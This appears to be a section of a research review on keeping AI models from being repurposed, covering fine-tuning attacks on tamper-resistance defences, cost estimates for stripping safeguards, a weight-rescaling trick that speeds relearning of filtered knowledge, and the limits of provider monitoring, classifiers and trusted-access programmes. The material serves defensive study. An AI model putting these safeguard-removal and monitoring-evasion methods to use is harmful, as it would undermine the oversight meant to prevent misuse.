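Developers of a defence choose the attacks they test it against, so tests by others count for more. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested TAR soon after its release and found that its resistance to 1,000-step attacks varied with the order of the attack's training examples, according to a revised version of the TAR paper. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced their earlier, better result to a software fault that had limited their test attacks to orders already used in training the model. They also found a good deal of material from the blocked field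 in their supposedly harmless data, and they retrained the models. The figures in the table above come from the corrected work. In nearly all their tests, resistance held steady for 500 steps and became erratic after that.

Representation Noising did poorly in a comparison by Tamirisa and colleagues. After their attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 74.5% of the time against a model with that defence, about as often as against an undefended model. The two models came from different generations of Llama, and the testers were proposing a rival method, so this is weaker evidence than a neutral test on one model would be.

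In the broadest test so far, *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tune the model on harmful material, two fine-tune it on harmless material, which can weaken a safeguard by accident, and one interferes with the model's internal signals while it runs. For each model and kind of tampering, they made 40 attempts with different settings and kept the most damaging one.

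Each attempt was scored from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model then answered harmful requests. An attempt counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, because a badly damaged model may agree to every harmful request yet be useless. Without this limit, the version of Qwen3-8B rated most harmful had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

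All 21 models ended up above 0.74 under the worst attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger size gave no protection. In a smaller trial, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 examples.

Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defences' inventors had released. TAR was the safest, with a worst score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. It also reduced general ability by far the most, lowering the MMLU-Pro score before any attack from 0.45 to about 0.18. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. CRL, a defence that works on the model's internal signals, preserved general ability. It lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made almost no difference against deliberate attacks.

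Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to each of three models themselves. TAR lowered the average harm score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. With four others (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD), the score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended result on the two models for which the paper gives this comparison. CTRL and T-Vaccine had the worst trade-off. They reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing, and attacks still brought the average harm score to at least 0.70.

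The defences did better against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps, with harmful material making up only 2% of the training data, and tuned two of the defences to resist it. On Qwen3-8B, Booster lowered the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full attack, no configuration kept the score below 0.82. The limits on the weaker attack are unrealistic for someone who holds the weights, but a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can limit the amount of training and inspect the data.

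TamperBench measures whether models still refuse harmful requests, but does not test whether they lack the knowledge to answer. TAR's own results were modest on refusal and much stronger on knowledge, so the benchmark provides little evidence against TAR's best result. It also provides no direct evidence about SOPHON, Representation Noising or Henderson and colleagues' method, because it does not include them.

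*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the whole field, is only slightly more encouraging. It finds that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but when other researchers test such defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps. The most resistant ones also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The review shares some authors with TamperBench, so the two are not fully independent, but the review draws on more than a dozen other studies. TAR's resistance became erratic at a similar point, 500 steps, in its developers' own tests.

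### Why researchers measure resistance as a cost

No block can make the forbidden training impossible for someone who holds the weights, since in the extreme case they can discard the weights and train a new model. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at best make this sufficiently onerous. Rosati and colleagues accordingly count a defence as successful if the attacker would need more training steps than they have the time or computing power to run. A defence that succeeds against a student can therefore fail against a company with more computing power.

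Fine-tuning steps are a convenient unit for experiments but a poor guide to what an attack costs, because the cost of a step depends on the size of the model and on how many examples the attacker uses at once. Casper and colleagues write that even when a model resists thousands of steps, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Suppose the attack costs $50 and takes half an hour. The last column of this table converts the cost into a researcher's working time at $150 an hour, the rate used in Chen and colleagues' comparison of researchers and agents.

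| Increase in cost | Price | Computing time | Equivalent in a researcher's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 10 times | $500 | 5 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 100 times | $5,000 | 2 days | 33 hours |
| 1,000 times | $50,000 | 3 weeks | 8 weeks |

A tenfold increase in cost is a real obstacle for a hobbyist. Many people would spend $50 and part of an evening to see what an assistant does without its block, but far fewer would spend $500. The extra time matters less because the computer can run overnight.

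A company would barely notice the $500, which buys about three hours of one researcher's work. Wen and colleagues' experiment, a single research project, cost about $18,000, or 360 times the assumed price of the attack. To deter an organisation with budgets of that size, a block would have to raise the cost of the attack by a factor of hundreds or thousands, and no outside test has shown an increase that large for the methods described here.

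Attackers may need several attempts, which raises the cost. Hossain and colleagues allowed themselves 40 tries. At $50 each, that many would cost $2,000, or $20,000 if the price of each try rose tenfold. But only the first attacker has to pay, because people can copy a tampered model as easily as the original. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards already exist. A hobbyist who can't afford $500 may only have to wait until someone else shares a tampered model.

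Whether a given increase deters anyone also depends on what else they could use. If tampering normally costs *C*, a block multiplies this by *m*, the blocked use is worth *V* to the attacker, and the cheapest substitute costs *S*, the attacker has no reason to tamper once

$$mC > \min(V, S)$$

When *V* is smaller than *S*, the block prevents the use. When *S* is smaller, the attacker goes elsewhere, and the developer has only kept its own model from being involved. Henderson and colleagues make the same point about restricting access, which achieves little if an equally capable model is freely available.

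For capabilities research, *S* is usually low, because the general-purpose model behind the assistant would do nearly as well. *S* is higher for an assistant that is better than any available alternative, but it falls over time. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by 6 to 12 months. A block on a leading model whose weights had leaked might therefore be useful for about that long.

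Data could be a greater obstacle to attackers than computing. A block that makes an attacker collect ten times as many examples is a serious hindrance if each example needs an expert in a dangerous field. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a bottleneck data is. It would be a slight one for capabilities research, because there are large public collections of code and mathematics problems and an agent can write more.

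### The case for a partial defence

The inventors of these defences mostly agree that determined attackers will get past them. Tamirisa and colleagues state that tamper resistance raises an attacker's initial costs but that attackers can eventually get around it, and they present it as a supplement to other measures. Rosati and colleagues likewise say that their defence is not yet comprehensive. Three of the inventors, Peter Henderson, Dan Hendrycks and Frank Rudzicz, also co-wrote the review by Casper and colleagues, which describes the aim so modestly.

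Their first argument is that partial deterrence is still useful. Attackers differ in money, skill and patience, and making tampering harder stops those who have the least, who may well be the most numerous. This is persuasive when each person has to do their own tampering, but less so when one skilled person can publish the tampered model. Even a weak defence can also keep well-meaning users from weakening the block by accident, as CRL did under harmless fine-tuning, and this would help an alignment team that retrains its assistant every few weeks.

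Developers can also improve the defense by training against attacks that have beaten it. An early version of TAR failed against one type of attack, which raised the biosecurity score to 58.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of that attack to the training, the score fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The repair helps only models not yet released because, as Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who has downloaded the old weights can keep them. An attacker therefore has unlimited time to find the one weakness they need.

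The stronger argument for such a block is that it adds to other protections. Henderson and colleagues point to Meta's first Llama model, which the company gave only to approved applicants but which soon leaked onto file-sharing networks. After a leak, a block in the weights is the last safeguard left. If an alignment assistant is a hosted model, an attacker would first have to steal it and then pay to undo the block. That extra step may cost little, but it could slow the thief down while others prepare.

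That reasoning applies to models a developer is trying to keep private. Once the developer publishes the weights, it has no theft to prevent and can't filter use through its own server. The block is the only protection left besides the licence terms, and removing it may cost less than a day's pay, based on Casper and colleagues' estimate.

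## Leaving knowledge out of the model from the start

If a developer never teaches a model an ability, they don't have to restrict it later. Jain and colleagues did this on a small scale when they pretrained a model on stories without plot twists. The developer of a large language model could do the same by removing the relevant text from the pretraining data. Only the company that pretrains the base model can do this, so the method isn't available to an alignment team that fine-tunes someone else's model.

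### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about the biology behind biological weapons. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens. To avoid working with truly dangerous material, the researchers targeted the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions cover.

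Their filter used a list of key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. It flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more specialised text. In the milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final stage and cleared almost half of them. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

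Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP benchmark, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing on the harder test, with no apparent loss on tests of other knowledge and common sense.

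O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted the whole attack, which lasted about 10,000 steps. The researchers put this at more than ten times what the best defences for finished models achieve. (TAR became erratic after 500 steps, though in a different test.) Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal signals for harmful text.

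The resistance is less impressive when measured in money. The attack ran for about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 if each rented for $3 an hour, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would add little to the cost. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

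Filtering does not stop a model from using knowledge that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the abstract.

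Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies. Removing toxic text from pretraining data has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise facts from a small share of the training documents, but don't need precise knowledge to be toxic or to try to comply with a harmful request. If so, a developer could use filtering to make an assistant ignorant of a subject but not to make it unwilling to help.

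### Filtering individual tokens

Discarding a whole document because of two sentences wastes the rest of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens from the training data. They tried to produce models that knew biology but not medicine, which is harder than separating biology from general knowledge, and trained models of various sizes up to 1.8 billion parameters.

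The researchers first had to identify the medical tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal signals into features that people can describe, to find about 600 medical features in an existing model. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated one. This method was too slow for a whole pretraining dataset, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" can be a term from virology or computer security. In the most effective version of the filter, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it.

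Rathi and Radford measure the slowdown from filtering by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss on medical text. For the largest model, an unfiltered model would need only 1/7,000 of the computing used to train the filtered one, a 7,000-fold slowdown. Filtering whole documents instead gave a slowdown of only about 30 times. Both slowdowns grew with the size of the model. On two medical exams the filtered models scored close to guessing, while their biology scores fell slightly and their scores in other subjects did not change.

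To test how well the filters resist attempts to restore the missing knowledge, the researchers compared them with RMU, a method that randomizes a finished model's internal signals for unwanted text. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical performance after token filtering as after RMU, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

The model with medical tokens removed learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered one, though it might have been expected to have trouble recognising them. Rathi and Radford think this is because it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. But the filtered models were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who removes a field can't easily set different rules for different parts of it.

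### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Every filter misses some documents, and a large model may learn a lot from the ones that get through. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes training on all the data but controlling where the network stores what it learns. In ordinary training, each example produces a small correction to every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these corrections depending on the example, so that text about viruses, for instance, mainly changes one designated group of neurons. After training, the developer deletes that group.

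In their largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the designated neurons initially made the model worse on both hazardous biology and general text, raising the loss by 1.69 and 1.94 respectively. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, then retrained it on two biology documents, as an attacker might. The loss on general text was then only 0.03 above its original level, while the loss on biology was still 0.18 above.

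Cloud and colleagues found that the effect on biology was almost as large when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement. They call this "absorption". Once the designated neurons have learned something useful about viruses, the model also uses them for related text that nobody labelled, so it is less likely to learn the same thing in other neurons.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed the idea further in work from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Their method updates the weights by

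$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m(x)\,\nabla_\theta L(x)$$

where *m*(*x*) is 1 for each weight that example *x* may change and 0 for the others. Text labelled as unwanted can change only the removable part. For some of the text labelled as harmless, they switch the removable part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. The remaining text can change everything.

The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and then removed its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The removable part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science.

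| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover biology | Tokens of biology text used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related fields | 350 | 92 million |
| Deleting the removable part | 350 | 92 million |

Deleting the removable part gave the same resistance as the stricter filter and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring fields, but the model needed about 5% more computing to reach the same performance on general text. The method also worked well when labels were missing. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. These models are too small to test for dangerous abilities, so the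 researchers measured only how well they predict text.

### Why missing information does not guarantee slow relearning

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) showed that an attacker won't necessarily need a long time to teach a model a subject it contains no information about. Rosati also led the earlier work on Representation Noising.

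The paper measures resistance by the "hitting time", the number of training steps until the loss on the attacker's data falls to a chosen threshold ε:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

Here θ is the weights the developer released, *A* is the attacker's training method, θ_t is the weights after *t* steps, and the average is over randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. To certify a model, a developer would have to prove that the hitting time is at least some number. Rosati and colleagues prove that a developer can't guarantee this based only on how much information about the harmful data or task is left at release. Even if none is left, relearning may take a single step.

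The reason is that the information describes the current model, while the speed of relearning depends on how its outputs change when the weights change. One of the paper's examples is a model with only two weights, *a* and *b*. It multiplies its input *x*, which is either 1 or −1, by *ab*. The attacker wants the output to equal *x*, so the loss is ½(*ab* − 1)². A developer could release the model with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, or with both weights at 0. In both cases the output is always 0, which gives no information about the right answer. With *b* = 1, one training step of size 1 moves *a* from 0 to 1, and the model then always gives the right answer. With both weights at 0, changing either one alone has no effect on the output, so gradient descent never moves them.

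Large language models can be rescaled in a similar way. An attention head compares tokens by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Multiplying the query weights by 8 and dividing the key weights by 8 leaves every product unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before. But plain gradient descent then updates the key weights as if their step size were 64 times larger, and the query weights as if theirs were 64 times smaller. An attacker can make this change in one pass over the weights, with no training.

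Rosati and colleagues tried it on two of the models from *Deep Ignorance*, which they fine-tuned on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps.

| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Steps to 60% on training questions (median) | Final score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 54.0% |

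Rescaling the weights made the filtered model learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. Rescaling in the other direction made the unfiltered model, which had been trained on all the biology, learn more slowly than the filtered one. The paper's introduction concludes that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found is an artifact of how the weights are scaled.

Rosati and colleagues' results do not show that filtering is useless. They ran each condition only three times, with 100 new questions, and their attack was far shorter than the 10,000 steps on scientific text in the original study. They also didn't try to speed up the unfiltered model, so they did not compare the two models at their fastest. Even after rescaling, the filtered model answered fewer new questions correctly, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers describe the result as a limit on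 certification, not on the usefulness of filtering. Developers can still filter, but they should test the model against attacks that begin by rescaling its weights.

The proof also depends on what counts as removed information. Leaving out a set of harmful documents makes the weights independent of those documents, but the model may still learn most of what the harmful task requires from the remaining text, which is the greater difficulty for an alignment assistant.

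### What a filter would cost an alignment assistant

The successful experiments removed subjects that are easy to separate from the rest of the training data, such as hazardous biology or medicine. Casper and colleagues, whose review shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, conclude that filtering can give lasting protection when it covers an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrower topic. They leave open whether filtering can separate closely connected skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems. Alignment and capabilities research are at least as closely connected, given Leike's remark that researchers in both spend most of their time on the same tasks.

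This table lists the skills used in three tasks to show the overlap between alignment and capabilities work. Interpreting a network and writing a safety benchmark are typical alignment work, while improving a training recipe is typical capabilities work. The breakdown is rough and does not come from an experiment.

| Skill | Interpreting a network | Writing a safety benchmark | Improving a training recipe |
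|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Record and change internal signals | Run models and score their answers | Change the training code |
| Machine learning | Know what the components do and train probes | Know what shortcuts models learn | Choose the data, step size and training objective |
| Experiment design | Check that a component causes the behaviour | Check that the test measures the right thing | Compare recipes fairly |
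| Specialist knowledge | The mathematics of internal signals | The failure itself, such as deception | Efficient use of processors |

Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data would barely reduce the assistant's performance on any of these tasks, unless the benchmark was about biology, so it would not hinder capabilities research either.

Removing all text about machine learning would make the assistant bad at improving training recipes, but also unable to interpret a network. It might still write questions for a benchmark, but it would struggle to run models on them or to notice a flaw like the one in WMDP, where the longest answer is often correct. Removing programming as well would leave an assistant that could discuss alignment but not run experiments.

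A narrower filter could remove only research on training recipes, such as papers on optimisers and on choosing data. Someone writing a benchmark would have little need for this knowledge, but someone interpreting a network would need it, because probes and sparse autoencoders are small models that the researcher has to train. Much safety research also consists of improving training recipes. Rathi and Radford, who aimed to make models safer, raised their token classifier's accuracy score from 0.794 to 0.856 by changing the type of model, its training objective, its data and its size. An assistant without knowledge of training recipes could not have helped them much.

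The developer could instead try to remove recipes meant to increase ability and keep those meant to increase safety. The classifier would have to tell them apart by purpose, even though both kinds of paper discuss loss, data and step sizes. Shilov and colleagues report that even for hazardous biology, the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the unwanted documents only at a precision of 44%. It would remove about 1,250 harmless documents along with 980 of every 1,000 hazardous ones. A classifier for capabilities research would probably do worse, and the harmless documents it removed would often be the alignment papers that the assistant most needs.

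Even if the developer accepts these losses, the assistant would still know how to program and design experiments, so it could probably learn about training recipes quickly if someone fine-tuned it on published research. The user may not need to retrain it. Chen and colleagues' agents begin each run by reading a survey of published methods, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* made good use of information in their prompts. A harness with web search could supply much of what the filter took out. Blocking search would prevent this, but alignment researchers need search too.

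Removable parts look more promising, because Cloud and colleagues designed gradient routing partly for overlapping skills. It might let a developer delete fewer abilities than a filter would have to. But Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same mechanisms. Absorption could make this worse for an alignment assistant. If the designated neurons learned how to tune a training run, the model would probably use them for alignment experiments too, and deleting them would damage its ability to do either.

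None of these groups tried to keep a model's skill at alignment research while removing its skill at capabilities research. A convincing experiment would have to measure both skills after filtering, and again after fine-tuning and with relevant papers in the prompt. It would also need a much larger model than any described here. The largest had 6.9 billion weights, and its makers trained it only until it answered half of the standard WMDP biology questions correctly.

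## Controlling who can use and fine-tune an assistant

A developer that can't separate alignment skills from capabilities skills inside a model can still choose who uses it. Shevlane (2022) describes the general method in *Structured Access*. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets other people use it without giving them the model itself. "Use controls" determine who may use the model and for what. "Modification and reproduction controls" stop users from getting around those limits by retraining the model or building a copy.

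Shevlane gives the example of a developer who doesn't want anyone to use a language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could filter medicine out of the training data, as Rathi and Radford did. Shevlane suggests leaving it in, asking applicants what they want the model for, and turning away anyone who wants diagnoses. For an alignment assistant, screening applicants has an advantage over filtering data, because a reviewer can consider the applicant's employer, project and record, while filtering is based only on text.

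Publishing only part of a model is less effective. Researchers at Microsoft released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users who found substitute code online had the full chatbot, and the rest got no text. Shevlane concludes that there is no "sweet spot" at which people know enough about such a tool for its good uses but too little for its bad ones. People can also pass the information on, and the developer can't take it back.

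For software that has to run on the user's own machine, researchers have trained models that work well only with a secret key, which the developer can store in protected hardware. Shevlane still calls controlling access on users' machines an uphill struggle, and later experiments on tamper resistance support his view.

### From keeping quiet to closing down

*Cyborgism* proposes increasingly strict precautions for a small group building tools for alignment researchers. The mildest are to avoid public demonstrations and to avoid making tools that work straight out of the box. If these "soft barriers" seem too weak, the group should keep important parts of the code closed and restrict who can use the tools. If the risk is still too great, it should be willing to abandon that line of work or shut down the project.

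According to the post, soft barriers will probably work less well the more the tools speed up research. A tool that saves ten minutes a week can stay obscure because few outsiders would bother to ask for it. If a tool doubles a researcher's output, users will tell their colleagues, and competitors will try to build their own. Logins and closed code should remain more effective, though people also have more reason to steal a more useful tool or lie on an application for access.

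The recent assistants' developers published their code without even the mildest of these barriers. Other researchers can check and extend the work, but the developers have given up control over who uses the tools.

### A hosted fine-tuning service, step by step

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. Shevlane anticipated such services and suggested that the developer vet each proposed change for safety. A provider could act at six points to prevent repurposing.

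A provider could begin by checking who the customer is. When OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning of its o4-mini model, it required organisations to verify themselves, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*. Any paying customer could use supervised fine-tuning on the smaller GPT-4.1 nano. An identity check lets the provider know whom to hold responsible, but not what the customer will train the model to do. Even if the company is honest, a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password could misuse its access.

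The customer then uploads training data, which the provider can search for malware or for answers that comply with harmful requests. Screening examples one by one can't guarantee what the model will learn from the whole set. With an alignment assistant, the provider would also struggle to infer the customer's purpose from the data. A customer might include deceptive statements to train a lie detector, or ordinary programming exercises to make the assistant better at capabilities research.

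Fine-tuning runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can inspect the data and the amount of training. For reinforcement learning, the customer also defines a grader that scores the model's answers, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains, and the provider can inspect that too. The grader may be the best evidence of the customer's purpose because it rewards the behavior the customer wants more of. But a grader for GSM8K math answers could come from a capabilities project or from an alignment team trying to restore math performance lost in safety training.

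The provider can also limit the amount of training, which made two defences more effective in Hossain and colleagues' tests. Microsoft pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job once it has cost $5,000, but the customer can resume it without further limit. The pause protects customers from unexpected bills but would do little against misuse. The $5,000 threshold is 100 times the $50 assumed earlier for removing an open-weight model's safeguards.

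Before releasing the tuned model to the customer, the provider can compare its responses to harmful requests with the original model's. This finds only the changes that the tests cover. A test limited to code would have missed the wider misbehaviour that Betley and colleagues found. Testing is even less useful for detecting an assistant meant for capabilities research, since a good alignment assistant should have the same skills. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* claims that the company's fine-tuning technique preserves the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs, but the document is promotional material for a small, old model.

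Once the fine-tuned model is in use, the provider can monitor requests and answers for as long as it keeps them. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of these records for its strongest models, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Under a newer arrangement for businesses, the records stay on the customer's cloud infrastructure. Automated monitoring still runs there, but by default the customer does any human review.

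A provider that monitors its assistant cannot see what customers do with the answers elsewhere. If a customer runs a harness like Chen and colleagues' on their own processors, the provider may see the code the agents write and the scores they read, but it cannot access the models they train.

Finally, the provider can withdraw access by closing an account or shutting off a tuned model or the base model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, then suspended access to both and later restored it. For Mythos 5, it restored access to a set of US organisations after the US government approved. A provider can't withdraw access to weights that people have already downloaded, or recover code or data that customers have saved.

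### Which leading models outsiders can fine-tune

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's timetable, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start after 7 May 2026. On 2 July, the company also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI shuts down their base models, which it plans to do for GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

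Developers could already fine-tune only a few models. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a May discussion on the company's forum, a user noted that supervised fine-tuning worked only with versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement fine-tuning only with o4-mini. The software company Tessl reports that OpenAI told developers it was closing the platform because its newest models need less fine-tuning.

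Other companies still offer some access to fine-tuning. In May 2026, Microsoft offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to customers generally and of GPT-5 in a private preview. It had also extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on its blog. Google Cloud offers supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning for several Gemini models.

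Anthropic has offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, its smallest model of that generation, through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. Sagar Shankaran, who founded a company that builds on such models, wrote in 2026 that this was still the only supported route.

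OpenAI and Anthropic seem to offer the public no way to fine-tune their leading models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable. This prevents most hostile fine-tuning by customers, but it does not prevent repurposing that requires only a new instruction and a new score to optimize.

### Trusted access to dangerous abilities

The same companies do offer some customers fewer restrictions through trusted access, in which a provider gives vetted users abilities that it withholds from the public. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, because of the model's skill at hacking. It gave the full cyber abilities only to a small group of "alpha testers". A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company would not name the organisations. OpenAI planned to widen access through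 Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

Since August 2026, Daybreak has had two tiers. Blue gives approved users general-purpose models with fewer blocks on defensive work. Red adds models that OpenAI trained for security research, including attempts to prove that a weakness is exploitable.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on a set of advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%.

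Blue removes filters that run outside the model, but this made little difference for these requests because Sol itself refused them. OpenAI had to train another version to change that. OpenAI made the comparison itself, using requests for which it recommends Red, so Blue may still help a lot with ordinary defensive work. But a provider that wants to offer different users different abilities needs to decide which restrictions to train into the weights and which to keep in software it can switch off.

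OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, requires legal attestations and monitors use. Individual users must have a hardware security key, so a stolen password isn't enough. Approved customers may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell access or build it into products for others. The standard safeguards stay in place until the customer turns on the reduced ones.

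In late November 2026, OpenAI applied these restrictions to requests about cybersecurity:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
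| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

In September, OpenAI planned to extend Astra's cyber abilities through Blue. By November, users could still get fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation had Red approval. To get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, they also had to use Red itself. Individuals could not apply for Red.

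Anthropic releases the same model under two names, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted users. Requests to Fable pass through classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model, a weaker model answers it instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests.

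An early public bounty programme tested the classifiers for more than 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026) describes a less restrictive version. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but the classifiers still redirect requests for exploits or penetration tests (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses). Anthropic planned to offer Mythos 5.1 through one programme for security teams and another for life scientists, initially only at US organisations.

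The safeguards also affect more general work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic says sending some tasks to weaker models probably lowered Fable's results.

By late November the two versions were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still describes as the same underlying model. Vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos. Since the versions differ only in their safeguards, Anthropic can change what a customer may do without retraining the model. But anyone who stole the weights would get the model without the classifiers.

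### Access for alignment researchers

In its 2022 plan to automate alignment research, OpenAI said it planned to give outside alignment researchers access to a useful model once it had trained one. It gave no date or terms and didn't say whether researchers could fine-tune the model. The company has since sold general-purpose models that can help with alignment research, but this only weakly fulfils the plan. None of the trusted-access programmes described here is for alignment researchers. Daybreak covers cybersecurity, and Anthropic's two programmes cover cybersecurity and the life sciences.

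Such a programme would unlock little for most alignment work. The classifiers Anthropic introduced with Fable cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and copying. They don't cover AI research, so alignment researchers don't need special permission to get help with improving a training run. The classifiers also don't stop anyone from using an alignment assistant for capabilities research.

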